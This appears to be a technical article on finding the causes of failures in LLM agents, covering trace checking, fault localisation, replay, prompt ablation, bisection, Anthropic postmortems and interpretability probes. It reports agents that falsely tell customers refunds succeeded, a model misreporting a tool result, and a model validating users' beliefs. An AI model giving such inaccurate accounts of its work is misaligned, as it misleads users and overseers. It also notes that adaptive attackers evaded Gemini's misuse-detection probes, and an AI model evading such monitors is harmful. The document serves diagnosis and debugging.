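A judge may overlook a wrong number in the middle of a long trace, but a program can check every number. AgentRx combines the two:

1. It converts the log to a common format.
2. A language model writes constraints that should hold in every run, using the tool descriptions and, if there is one, the written policy.
3. At each step, the model adds constraints that follow from the task and from what has happened so far.
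4. AgentRx checks the constraints that apply to the step, using code for structured data and a language model for questions of meaning.
5. It logs each violation with the evidence, and a judge uses the trace and the log to choose the critical step.

In one run, a shop assistant agent looked up a product and told the customer there were 11 T-shirt options. AgentRx wrote a constraint that counted the options in the tool's reply, and the count showed that 11 was wrong. For the refund agent, a constraint requiring the order number in the look-up to match the one in the customer's message would flag step 2.

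Barke and colleagues measured how much the violation log helped a GPT-5 judge find the exact step:

| Runs | Median number of steps | Judge alone | Judge with violation log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail customer service | 36 | 29.9% | 42.7% |
| Mixed tasks from older benchmarks | 10 | 51.9% | 61.5% |
| Magentic-One | 33 | 32.6% | 34.1% |
| Cloud service incidents | 3 | 80.2% | 81.7% |

AgentRx helped most on the customer-service runs, which came with a written policy, unlike those from Magentic-One and the cloud service. The high scores for cloud incidents are weak evidence about longer runs, since half of those traces have three steps or fewer. A cheaper version of AgentRx that writes all its constraints at once cost 18 cents per trace, compared with five cents for the judge alone.

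A real violation may not be at the step where the run first went wrong. In one Magentic-One run, the orchestrator planned the rest of the task as if it had downloaded a PDF, which it had not. AgentRx focused on step 51, where a content filter blocked the run, and missed the earlier mistake. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference*, try to correct for this by giving each component a suspicion score that rises with its share of violated checks and with how early it runs. Early components can affect more of the run, but the score will mislead an engineer when the early violation is harmless.

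### Comparing failed and successful runs

If an agent succeeds at a task in some runs and fails in others, an engineer can compare the runs and look for actions that are more common in the failures. Spectrum-based fault localisation, a long-established debugging method, does this with lines of code. *Who is Introducing the Failure?* (Ge, Xie and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to agents in a system called FAMAS.

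The comparison gives each action a suspiciousness score. One common formula is Ochiai's:

score = a / √[(a + b)(a + c)]

Here a is the number of failed runs that contain the action, b is the number of failed runs that don't, and c is the number of successful runs that contain it.

Suppose the shop runs a refund request 100 times with a tool that sometimes times out, and the agent pays twice in 20 runs. In 18 of those 20, it retried the refund without checking the payment record. It did the same in 12 of the 80 successful runs, where the original payment happened not to have gone through. The score is

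18 / √(20 × 30) = 18 / 24.5 ≈ 0.73

Reading the customer's message, which happens in all 100 runs, scores only 20 / √(20 × 100), or 0.45. The scores rank actions but are not probabilities. Of the 30 runs with an unchecked retry, 60% failed, compared with 3% of the other 70. Scores from different formulas aren't comparable. Tarantula and Jaccard, two alternatives that Ge and colleagues list, give the unchecked retry 0.86 and 0.56 from the same counts.

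A symptom can score higher than its cause. If the agent apologises for a double payment in 19 of the failed runs and three of the successful ones, the apology scores 0.91. The engineer should therefore look at when each suspicious action happened as well as its score. An omission, such as a missing check, leaves no action to count, so the shop could count "refund retried without a check" as an event of its own, as in the example above.

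For agents, the hard part is deciding when two actions are the same, because their wording varies between runs. FAMAS uses a language model to reduce every log to agents, actions and resulting states, then groups those with the same meaning. It also adjusts for how active each agent is, so that rarely used agents aren't left out of the ranking. On Who&When, it found the exact faulty step in 29.35% of runs. In one run that failed because of a badly worded web search, an ordinary judge had picked a later step whose output contained "Error" and "file not found". The bad search recurred across failed runs, while successful runs usually used a different search.

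Chen and colleagues tried to reproduce FAMAS and several other methods without runnable code from their developers, but could not match the published results. The comparison also requires many repeated runs. It works badly when the agent always fails, because every action that appears in all the failures then scores 1.

### Running the task again with one step changed

The definition of a decisive error suggests testing a suspected step by correcting it and seeing whether the run succeeds. DoVer automates this test. It splits the trace into separate attempts at the task, because agents often make a new plan after getting stuck. In each attempt, a language model picks a step that may be faulty and writes a correction to the orchestrator's plan or instructions. DoVer then restores the run to that point, applies the correction and lets the agents continue.

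Using DoVer with Magentic-One, Ma and colleagues turned 18% of failed runs into successes on one set of research tasks and 28% on another. On mathematics problems with a different agent framework, they recovered 49%. The Magentic-One reruns confirmed or refuted 30–60% of the proposed explanations and left the rest undecided. DoVer can change the orchestrator's instructions, but it can't give a browsing agent an ability it lacks, so a run may keep failing even if the suspected instruction was wrong.

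Success after correcting the suspected step doesn't prove that the step was the only cause of the failure, since different changes can each make the same run succeed. The success may also be luck, so the engineer should rerun the task several times with and without the correction and compare the success rates.

Long reruns are harder to interpret because one altered step changes the prompts and tool results that follow. Xia and colleagues cite this as one reason conclusions from such tests can be unstable. Chen and colleagues therefore watched only the three steps after each correction, and checked whether the agent behaved as expected and avoided the earlier problem. Their method, which needs a working copy of the whole system, tested up to three candidate steps per run and modestly raised average step accuracy, from 30.3% to 33.3%.

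In *HPFA*, Zhu, Lai and colleagues (2026) reduce the number of reruns by pairing the failed run with a successful one of similar length. They map which steps depend on which, find where the two runs diverge, and test corrections only there. They define a root cause as the earliest step for which some replacement leads to success. Taken literally, this definition could include a step with nothing wrong in it. For example, a detailed warning inserted at step 1 of the refund run might have prevented the wrong look-up at step 2.

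### Locators trained on labelled failures

Reruns can also produce training data for a model that locates the error without reruns. AgenTracer (2025), as Zhu and colleagues describe it, collects labels by correcting steps and replaying the runs, and by injecting faults. It then trains a small language model to predict the decisive step from a failed trace.

The locator that Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) present in *RecordRoute* is much simpler and contains no language model. It describes each step by the words and short strings of characters in its text, which preserves details such as tool names and fragments of error messages. From these features φ it calculates a score ρ = w · φ, where the weights w come from training. For each pair of a faulty step and another step in the same trace, training reduces the loss

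log(1 + exp(−(ρ_faulty − ρ_other)))

which is small when the faulty step has the higher score. For a new trace, RecordRoute scores every step and picks the highest. It takes about nine milliseconds on an ordinary processor, including a prediction of the type of error.

In November 2026, Duan and colleagues reported that RecordRoute, a trained locator, found the exact step at which the run went wrong in 90.9% of the 6,257 failures in Who&When Pro, a benchmark of injected errors. On 218 natural failures from TraceElephant, it found the exact step in only 27.1%, even after they retrained it on other failures from that benchmark. It still did better on these failures than the other trained locators and the three open-weight language models they tested.

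### Why natural failures are harder

Some of the difference comes from the length of the traces. Runs average about six recorded steps in Who&When Pro and about 27 in TraceElephant. Guessing at random finds roughly 31% of the injected errors and 9% of the natural ones, and RecordRoute finds about three times as many of each. But length can't explain all of the difference, because RecordRoute's first choice was right only 37.5% of the time on CatchBench, whose natural failures have about nine steps each. RecordRoute also had far fewer natural failures to learn from.

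Injected errors may leave recognisable traces in the text. When the researchers removed the task descriptions and masked the content words, RecordRoute still found 86.8% of the injected errors. It evidently needs little of a step's content to recognise an injected error, and may have learned patterns produced by the injection process. Errors in natural runs may lack these patterns, since a wrong order number there looks just like a right one.

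RecordRoute also depends on being trained on similar agents. When Duan and colleagues tested it on agent frameworks left out of its training, it found 49.0% of the injected errors, while always choosing the last step would have found 49.4%. RecordRoute did better than StepFinder, another trained locator, on seven of the eight frameworks, but the shop still shouldn't expect a locator trained on other companies' agents to work on its own agents.

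The labels also differ in quality. Whoever injects an error knows where it is, but annotators have to judge where a natural failure occurred. TraceElephant's annotators first worked independently and reached a Krippendorff's alpha (a chance-corrected measure of agreement, like kappa) of 0.64 for the step and 0.72 for the agent. They then settled their disagreements by discussion, which produces a single label even if more than one answer was reasonable.

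In their work on DoVer, Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 of the labels in Who&When and considered 14 of them uncertain. In nine of these cases, the agents had made several attempts at the task, each with its own mistake. In five, two agents shared the blame, as when an orchestrator told a browsing agent to click on a button that didn't exist and the browsing agent clicked on something unrelated. In seven, the reviewers saw no clear error at the labelled step. (Some cases had more than one problem.)

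GPT-5 matched the label in 53% of the 15 certain cases and 7% of the uncertain ones. For GPT-4o, the figures were 44% and 24%. Uncertain labels lower the measured accuracy, but the models also missed about half of the errors that the reviewers thought were clear. The groups are small, and some cases may be uncertain because they are difficult.

### Models that encode the right step but name another

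A judge model that gives the wrong step may still contain information about the right one. In October 2026, Zheng and colleagues tested probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, on seven open-weight models with up to seven billion parameters. For every model, the probe found the exact step more often than the best of three prompting methods, on both the short and long runs of Who&When. With Qwen 7B on short runs, the probe found the exact step 47.6% of the time, compared with 14.3% for the best prompting method.

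The researchers then strengthened the connection inside each model between the parts that attend to the faulty step and those that produce the answer. With this change, Qwen 7B identified the right step in 30.2% of short runs, and the other models also did better than they had with their best prompts. The method needs labelled traces to choose which parts to connect, but it doesn't need a label for the trace it is diagnosing.

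Some of the gap may come from the probes' training on labelled examples, which the prompted models did not have. For instance, a probe could learn where annotators usually place the mistake. The experiment also required access to the models' weights. A team that relies on a closed model will get more from a stronger judge, since GPT-5.6 Terra and Opus 4.8 identified the right step on long runs more often than any of the probes on small models did.

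### How to use an uncertain ranking

The shop should ask for a short list of candidate steps. On CatchBench, RecordRoute's first choice was the faulty step in 37.5% of runs, but the faulty step was among its first three choices in 77.8%. Those traces are short, so three steps picked at random would include the faulty one about 35% of the time. On a 40-step trace, a list of three would save much more reading but would also be more likely to miss the error.

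Before reading the suspect steps, an engineer can run the shop's existing code checks. If the payment record contradicts the tool's reply, the engineer doesn't need a judge to interpret the model's reasoning. The engineer should then compare each suspect step's input with its output. If the input was already wrong, the cause lies in an earlier step. This happens often because early errors are the hardest to locate. In TraceElephant's Magentic-One runs, the judge found the right step for 8% of the errors in the first third of a run and 52% of those in the last third.

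Attributions are more useful when counted across many runs. In the long runs of Who&When, all three GPT-4o judging methods correctly identified the agent responsible for the most failures, despite their poor record on individual runs. If a judge blames the order look-up in 25 of the shop's 40 failed runs, the look-up is a sensible place to start. The engineer should still read perhaps ten of those traces, because a judge biased towards blaming the look-up could produce the same count.

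The engineer can then rerun a few of the failures with and without a correction at the suspected step. If two colleagues still disagree about whether the look-up or the missed check caused the wrong refund, they can correct each in turn and see how often the refund comes out right.

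## Finding the faulty component of a product

Suppose the shop's failed runs all go wrong at the same step. The refund call returns without moving any money, but the agent tells the customer that her €80 is on its way. An engineer who knows the step still doesn't know what to change, because the fault could be in the system prompt, a retrieved page, the refund tool, the harness, the inference server or the model. *DAAF* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a retrieval step can run correctly and still use old information because a rule elsewhere in the product selected that information.

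To separate these causes, the engineer needs to make the failure happen again and then change one component at a time.

### Reproducing the failure from the saved context

Restarting the task is a poor way to reproduce a failure, because the model may make different calls along the way and never reach the situation in which it went wrong.

In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a tool that replays an agent's run with the earlier steps fixed. While the agent runs, the tool records the task, the starting state, the settings, and every request to a model or tool with its reply. For a replay, it restarts the agent, checks that each request matches the original, and returns the recorded reply. From the suspect step on, the live model and tools answer the requests. If a request doesn't match, the replay stops, which may be a sign that the harness now builds its requests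 differently.

Replay reproduced the original failure in 81% of attempts on 536 failed runs from three agent frameworks, compared with 68% for a full rerun. Replay's advantage was about 10 percentage points when it reused only two or three steps, and 26 points when it reused nine or more. Some replays failed because something outside the software had changed. In one, Wikipedia's API rejected a request that it had answered in the original run.

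One successful rerun is weak evidence that a fix worked. Luan and colleagues also reran 54 successful runs three times each, unchanged, and 85 of the 162 attempts failed. The engineer should therefore send the saved context to the unchanged product perhaps 50 times before trying a fix. If the agent makes the false claim in 40 of those replays, a change that removes the cause will be easy to recognise.

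### Swapping one component at a time

For the false refund message, the engineer could work through these tests, starting with the cheapest:

| Component | Test, with everything else fixed | Result that points to this component |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | Compare the model's raw reply with the calls that ran | The reply contains a refund call that the harness never ran |
| Tool | Replace the tool's reply with one that matches the payment record | The false claims stop |
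| Retrieved documents | Replace the retrieved page with the current policy | The false claims stop |
| System prompt | Restore the last prompt that worked, then remove lines singly | The false claims stop |
| Inference server | Send the identical request to the same model on another server | The failure rate differs between servers |
| Model | Send the identical request to the previous model version | The rate differs, and no other test has explained the failure |

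The model is the last component to check because a stronger model may hide a fault elsewhere. If the refund tool returns an ambiguous status, one model may check the payment record while another reports success without checking. Switching to the first model would stop the false claims but leave the tool faulty.

Each test has to change only one thing. Deleting a set of instructions also shortens the prompt, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes, so an improvement could come from either change. The engineer can check which by replacing the deleted text with neutral text of the same length.

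Replacing a component with a version known to work is usually a better way to check it for faults than removing it. *Agents that Matter* (2026) compared removing agents from multi-agent systems, replacing them, and improving their prompts. In two of the systems, removing the agent that wrote code lowered the success rate by more than 60 percentage points, while improving its prompt raised it by only two or three. Removing a component shows how much the product needs it, which may be a lot even when the component works correctly.

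After a component is swapped, the rest of the old trace no longer reliably shows what would have happened. In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) switched between two small models partway through coding tasks and let the new model continue in a restored copy of the environment. When the switch came early, the next action differed from the one in the old trace in 74–77% of cases. It also differed in 6–35% of the control runs, where the original model continued from the same point. If the shop tries a new model from the failed refund call onwards, it should also rerun the old model from there as a control, with the payment records restored both times.

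### Removing prompt lines and shrinking the input

In July 2025, after its chatbot Grok began posting offensive replies on X, xAI used prompt ablation, removing parts of the prompt to measure their effect. According to xAI's statement, quoted by Willison (2025), the experiments traced the behaviour to three lines, including one instruction not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct and another to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that an update to other code, live for 16 hours, had brought these deprecated instructions back. xAI had to find this code change as well as the harmful text identified by the ablation.

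A line of instructions can affect behaviour that it doesn't mention. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Instruction Bleed*, tested an agent that scores how well a candidate fits a job. They added an irrelevant category to a shared rules file, and the average score rose by 0.17 on a five-point scale, with a 95% interval from 0.03 to 0.31. No recommendation changed, and a 200-line module about recipes had no detectable effect. The test used only 12 job descriptions, so the evidence is modest, but it is a reason to run the whole test suite when a single line changes. If the shop shortens its instructions on tone, it should still test the approval rule.

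The same approach works on a long conversation or document. Delta debugging, an established method for ordinary software, automates it with an algorithm called ddmin:

1. Divide the failing input into two parts and test each one alone.
2. If one part still causes the failure, keep it and discard the rest.
3. Otherwise, remove one part at a time. If the failure survives a removal, discard that part for good.
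4. If neither step makes the input smaller, divide it into smaller parts and repeat.
5. Stop when removing any single remaining piece makes the failure disappear.

Suppose a conversation has eight customer messages, and the agent fails only if the conversation contains both message 2, which mentions an earlier refund, and message 7, which asks whether the money has been sent. Neither half causes the failure alone. When the algorithm divides the conversation into quarters, it can remove messages 3 and 4, then 5 and 6, and eventually leave only messages 2 and 7. As with generated test cases, each trial needs several runs.

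*DDOR* (2026) applies this method to harmless prompts that a model wrongly refuses, and finds the smallest fragment that triggers the refusal. In one example, it isolated the phrase "create misleading and convincing hoaxes". *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) uses ddmin to reduce the worked examples in a prompt.

### Searching the change history

If the agent worked last month, the engineer can look for the change that broke it. Bisection tests the version in the middle of the history, discards the half that can't contain the change, and repeats. It needs about six tests for 64 changes. *Time Travel* (2025) notes that the method assumes every version before the faulty change is good and every later one is bad, and that tests whose results vary between runs break this assumption. If a faulty version passes its test by chance, the search continues in the wrong half.

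Google's engineers dealt with unreliable tests by tracking the probability that each change caused the failure, instead of discarding half the changes after each test run as ordinary bisection does. Henderson, Dorward and colleagues (2023), in *Flake Aware Culprit Finding*, tested this method on more than 13,000 test breakages and found that it located the faulty changes more accurately than bisection. However, their model assumes that a broken version always fails its test, so a single pass clears every change up to that version. This assumption doesn't suit a refund agent, which may be faulty and still pass nine times out of ten.

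The tool that hauntsaninja (2026), in *Git Bayesect*, describes is a better fit because it looks for a change in the failure rate. Suppose false claims rose from 2% to 10% after one of four changes, A to D in order, and each is equally likely to be the cause. The engineer tests the version that includes A and B. If A or B is to blame, a run fails with probability 0.10, and otherwise with probability 0.02. After one failure, Bayes' rule gives

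P(A | failure) = (0.25 × 0.10) / (0.25 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.02 + 0.25 × 0.02) ≈ 42%

B also has 42%, while C and D have 8% each. One clean run barely changes these probabilities, and it takes about 35 in a row to make C and D 20 times as likely as A and B. The search needs far fewer runs with a saved case that reliably triggers the failure. If that case fails 80% of the time in faulty versions and 5% in good ones, two clean runs are enough. The tool can also estimate the two rates during the search, and it picks the version whose result it expects to be most informative.

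Each version has to build its own context from the stored messages and records. If the engineer sends the same finished text to the model every time, a fault in the code that assembles the text will never appear. The tool also assumes there is only one change to find.

### When no single swap removes the failure

When two faults contribute to a failure, an engineer may have to correct both or only one. Suppose an outdated policy page and an outdated line in the prompt both state that refunds are automatic. Either one can mislead the model on its own, so the engineer has to correct both. In a different product, the model might make the false claim only when the tool returns an ambiguous status and the prompt requires a cheerful confirmation. Correcting either of these stops the failure.

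Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI*, tested whether replay could distinguish these situations. Correcting one message at a time found none of the cases that needed two corrections. Also testing every pair finds them, but n components then require n + n(n − 1)/2 tests, or 21 for the six components of the refund agent. The researchers avoided more than half of the replays by testing only pairs of messages that came from different agents, did not influence each other, and fed into a later step. This worked on simulated failures with a complete map of the dependencies. When they hid 10% of the links in this map, the share of cases with a fully correct answer fell from 100% to 55%.

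The shop can often avoid testing pairs by swapping components in both directions. It first puts each old component into the failing product, then puts each new component into the old, working product. If the policy page and the prompt line can each cause the failure alone, only the second round finds them. If the failure needs both the ambiguous status and the demand for a confirmation, only the first round finds them. This takes 12 tests for six components and can still miss more complicated combinations.

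Interactions between components may be common. Yuan and colleagues studied a telephone company's support agent in a benchmark that checks outcomes automatically. They replaced five parts of the agent, such as its policy text and instructions. A replacement changed the outcome in 11% of cases when it was the only change, and in 31% when they tested it in combination with others. Testing replacements one at a time missed 89% of the task-component pairs where a replacement had an effect in some combination. They ran each configuration only twice, so some of those effects may be due to chance.

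These results also suggest caution about asking a model to name the faulty component. An LLM given the trace and the list of possible replacements chose a useful one for 41% of failed tasks, compared with 37% for a random choice and 81% for a predictor trained on the results of thousands of earlier replacements.

### Claude Code in March and April 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes how three separate changes complicated the search for the cause of user complaints that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, was getting worse. The changes began and ended on different dates and affected different sessions. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first it could not distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback, and neither its staff's own use nor its evaluations reproduced the problems.

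| Change | When it was live | Models | Sessions affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Those on the default setting |
| Repeated deletion of earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Those resumed after more than an hour idle |
| Prompt line limiting length | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Those that received the new prompt |

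The first change was a deliberate one: Anthropic lowered the default effort to medium because Opus 4.6 at high effort sometimes thought for so long that the interface appeared frozen. Tests had shown that medium effort gave slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits for most tasks, so Anthropic knew about the loss but misjudged how much users would mind. Most users stayed on the default even after Anthropic added notices about the setting, and Anthropic reversed the change after more complaints.

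A bug deleted Claude's earlier reasoning, which normally stays in the conversation, where the model can see why it made each edit. Anthropic caches recently processed text to make the next request cheaper, but the cache expires after a period of inactivity. Engineers therefore meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user resumed a session after an hour. Instead, the code deleted it on every later turn and kept only the most recent block. Claude continued to work but became forgetful and repetitive, and it chose tools oddly. The deletions also caused requests to miss the cache, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner.

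This bug got past human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in resumed sessions, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One affected message queuing on internal servers. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning and suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when engineers tested a public build. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. It later had Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6 review the faulty code changes. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the relevant repositories, but Opus 4.6 did not.

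The prompt line limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100, unless a task needed more detail. Anthropic had tested it for several weeks and found no regressions. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the system prompt and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop with the line present for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic restored the earlier prompt on 20 April. It attributes the harm to the line combined with other prompt changes, so the line may have a different effect in another prompt.

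The postmortem doesn't give the number of tasks or the uncertainty, but a drop of this size is easy to miss. If the success rate fell from 80% to 77%, an unpaired comparison would need about 2,900 runs of each prompt to detect the drop reliably. Anthropic now plans to run broad evaluations of each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, continue testing individual lines, and have more of its staff use the exact public build.

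### The infrastructure faults of 2025

The Claude Code changes did not affect Anthropic's API, so a developer who sent requests directly to the model would not have noticed them. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the faults of August and September 2025 to the inference infrastructure. With these faults, the same request could succeed once and fail the next time.

A routing error sent some short requests for Sonnet 4 to servers configured for very long contexts. The error affected 0.8% of requests when it began on 5 August, and a routine change to load balancing on 29 August made it much worse. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users had trouble repeatedly while others had none. The share of misrouted requests never exceeded 0.18% on Amazon's Bedrock service,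 while it peaked at 16% on Anthropic's own API. Sending identical requests through both services could therefore have revealed the fault, provided the tester started a new conversation each time.

A separate misconfiguration on servers with Google's TPU chips occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, such as Thai characters in an English reply. The remaining bug was in the compiler for those chips. A fast, approximate operation for finding the most likely tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. A workaround added in December 2024 had hidden the bug. Anthropic removed the workaround in late August because its engineers thought they had fixed the underlying problem.

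This bug appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on. Engineers isolated it with a short program that gave correct results on ordinary processors and wrong ones on TPUs. They could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4, but they rolled back the change there too as a precaution.

Anthropic's evaluations had missed the degradation partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a task can still succeed after a corrupted token. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't submitted as feedback.

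### What user reports and telemetry add

Users reported problems in situations that the tests had left out. The developer Simon Willison had 11 Claude Code sessions open when he read the 2026 postmortem and often worked in stale ones, according to devtake's *Anthropic admits three Claude Code bugs quietly tanked quality for six weeks*. Anthropic had treated stale sessions as a corner case. Users also noticed that their limits were running out faster, which a test of code quality would not measure. In 2025, reports about Opus 3 matched the compiler bug and led Anthropic to roll back the change for that model.

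Some users can supply measurements too. InfoQ (2026) describes an audit by Stella Laurenzo of 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted from researching code before changing it to editing it straight away, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Anthropic's postmortem does not confirm all her claims, but the symptoms it describes closely match hers. A dated shift in the order of tool calls gives an engineer a better idea of where to look than a complaint that "Claude got worse".

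The most useful reports include a specific example that engineers can replay. The shop's complaint form should therefore attach the run's identifier and, with the customer's permission, its trace. Each trace should record the prompt version, harness build, model, settings, provider, time since the last message, and any text that the harness deleted. For Claude Code, counting the reasoning blocks in each request, with separate counts for sessions that had been idle and those that had not, would probably have exposed the caching bug within days. In 2025, the equivalent would have been labelling each request with the group of servers that handled it.

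Such labels greatly reduce the amount of data a team needs. Suppose 5% of the shop's conversations are resumed after a long pause, and a bug raises the rate of false refund claims in them from 2% to 12%. The overall rate rises only from 2% to 2.5%, and the shop would need about 14,000 conversations from before the change and another 14,000 from after it to detect the difference. If it looks at resumed conversations separately, it needs only about 100 from each period, which it would find among about 2,000 conversations per period.

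## Looking for the cause inside the model

The shop's engineers have corrected the tool's reply, replaced the policy page, restored the old prompt and moved to another server. The agent still tells customers it has made refunds when it has not, so the fault is probably in the model. The engineers could switch models, and many teams should. Looking inside the model makes more sense for a team that plans to retrain it, or that needs to know whether the false claims are isolated or part of a wider pattern.

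The team also needs access to the data each method uses. The simplest method requires only token probabilities, but most of the others require the model's weights, and one requires its training data. The examples below assume that the shop runs an open-weight model.

A model processes text in a stack of layers. For every token, each layer produces a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, which the next layer uses. Most of the methods below read or change these numbers.

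### Uncertainty in token probabilities

The input to this method is a set of probabilities for the possible answers, and the output is a ranking of cases for people to check. For example, the shop could have the model classify each reply from the refund tool as "refunded", "failed" or "pending". Hu, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation and Improvement of Fault Detection for Large Language Models*, compared nine ways of choosing which cases to check, including these four:

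| Signal | Formula | Clear case (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) | Doubtful case (0.48, 0.45, 0.07) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | p₁ | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| Margin | p₁ − p₂ | 0.85 | 0.03 |
| Entropy | −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ | 0.39 | 0.90 |
| DeepGini | 1 − Σ pᵢ² | 0.19 | 0.56 |

p₁ is the highest probability and p₂ is the second highest. Low values of the first two signals, or high values of the last two, indicate uncertainty.

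Simple signals such as the margin did comparatively well, but all the methods worked less well on language models than on older classifiers. The models were overconfident on three of the four tasks. Averaging the probabilities over several rewordings of the prompt helped, improving fault coverage by about 70% in the best case. Hu and colleagues prompted the models to state their own probabilities. This also works with closed models, but a stated probability may differ from the one the model computes for a token.

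These signals find cases where the model is uncertain. If training has given the agent a strong tendency to announce success, the false confirmation may have a probability of 99%, and all four signals will rank it among the safest replies.

### Linear probes

The simplest kind of probe is linear, meaning that it classifies activations by a weighted sum. Based on the procedure that Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe, the shop could build one that detects failed refunds:

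1. Collect contexts that end with the refund tool's reply, and label each by whether the refund went through.
2. Run them through the model and save the activations x from one layer near the middle.
3. Train a list of weights w and a constant b so that w · x + b is high for failed refunds and low for successful ones.
4. Choose a threshold, then test the probe on contexts that differ from the training examples.

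If the probe detects the failure in runs where the agent then announces success, the activations contain the information. The engineers should then look at what happens between the agent reading the tool's reply and writing its message. A similar gap appeared in failure attribution, where probes located faulty steps that the models did not name.

A working probe doesn't prove that the model uses the information. The probe may also have learned something else that varies with the label, such as the length of error messages. This is a likely explanation if the probe fails on an error worded in a new way.

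Another problem is that a basic probe averages its score over all tokens, so a short but important passage has little effect on the score of a long text. If 20 tokens score 5 and the rest score −0.1, the average is 0.92 in a text of 100 tokens and −0.09 in one of 10,000. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short texts did badly on long ones. They improved the results by using the highest-scoring tokens instead of an average, though the probes also needed varied training data to work well across different kinds of conversation.

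Google now uses such probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In tests, the best ones were about as accurate as a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The researchers also combined the two, using the probe's result when its score was extreme and sending the remaining 8% or so of cases to Flash. The combination made fewer errors than either did alone, although the error bars were wide. None of the techniques did much to stop attackers who adapted to the probes. The shop doesn't face such attackers when it looks for its own agent's mistakes, but it would have to show that a probe can detect them.

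Running a probe on live traffic takes careful engineering, and *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) presents a software library for doing it. The server rearranges its batch of customers' tokens at every step, so the library has to keep working out which activations belong to which customer. In Llama-type models on the popular vLLM engine, the obvious way of capturing activations returns only part of the numbers the probe needs. The probe would still produce scores, but they would be wrong. If the probe detects a problem, vLLM will usually generate at least one more token before it can stop.

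Rounding differences between servers are less of a worry. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* tested 768 probes and found that the ones applied to a fixed prompt still worked when batch size or numerical precision changed.

### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only what somebody has trained it to find. A sparse autoencoder is a second neural network that breaks activations down into parts without any labels. Its training rewards it for rebuilding each activation a from a few directions in a very large dictionary:

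a ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a direction, called a *feature*, and b is a constant. For any one token, almost all the strengths f are zero. To interpret a feature, a person or a language model reads the texts that activate it most strongly and proposes a label, such as "Russia" or "deliberate error". The result is a list of active features for each token, which can suggest causes that nobody had considered.

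The labels are guesses, and the method has critics. *Methodological disaster zone*, a commentary on this kind of research, discusses the complaint that training autoencoders is more art than science. It also cites AxBench, a benchmark for detecting and steering concepts in models, on which autoencoders did worse than simple baselines. If the shop already knows what it is looking for, it should try a linear probe first.

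### Changing activations to test a cause

A feature can be active during a false claim without causing it. To test for a cause, researchers change the activations and see whether the output changes.

In activation patching, an engineer copies activations from one run of the model into another. Suppose one wording of the refund error leads to a false confirmation 80% of the time, and a second wording of the same length does so 5% of the time. The engineer runs both, then repeats the first run while replacing the activations at one layer and one token with those from the second. If the probability of a false confirmation falls to 10%, the difference at that layer and token affects the answer. Repeating this for every layer and token shows where differences between the two runs affect the answer.

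An engineer can also set a single feature to its average value, but testing millions of features this way would take too long. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, estimate the effect of each feature from one calculation. If L is the model's loss on a reply (its negative log probability), setting feature d to its average changes the loss by approximately

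ΔL ≈ −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

Here g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations, a is the feature's current activation and ā is its average over many texts. If g · d is −0.5 and the feature is 2 units above its average, setting it to the average would raise the loss by about 1, making the reply about 2.7 times less likely. The estimate is poor when the gradient changes a lot between a and ā.

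The researchers compared good and bad replies to the same prompts, so that what the replies had in common would largely cancel out. They used 35 pairs from a model trained on false health information and 148 pairs from a model that sometimes validated users' beliefs when it shouldn't have. They then tested the 100 highest-ranked features by *steering*, which means adding a feature's direction to the activations, or subtracting it, while the model writes. This ranking found more features that changed the behaviour than ranking by difference in activation.

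The same feature ranked highest in both cases. It was most active on heated political writing, and strengthening it increased misaligned replies by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. This is stronger evidence than a label, but strengthening a feature a lot can also produce a behaviour through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. Weakening the feature in the faulty model is a better test of whether it caused the original failure.

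### A misreported tool result in Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) describes a fault much like the shop's. In an audit, a tool returned 492 for a mathematics problem whose correct answer was 491, but the model told the user that the tool had returned 491. The first features the researchers found concerned bugs and deception, so they investigated whether the model intended to deceive.

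They then computed an attribution graph, which traces how earlier features contribute to an output. The tool's reply pushed the output towards 492, but the model had worked out 491 while processing the question, before it called the tool, and this earlier answer had more influence. Anthropic concluded that the false report did not come from an intention to deceive.

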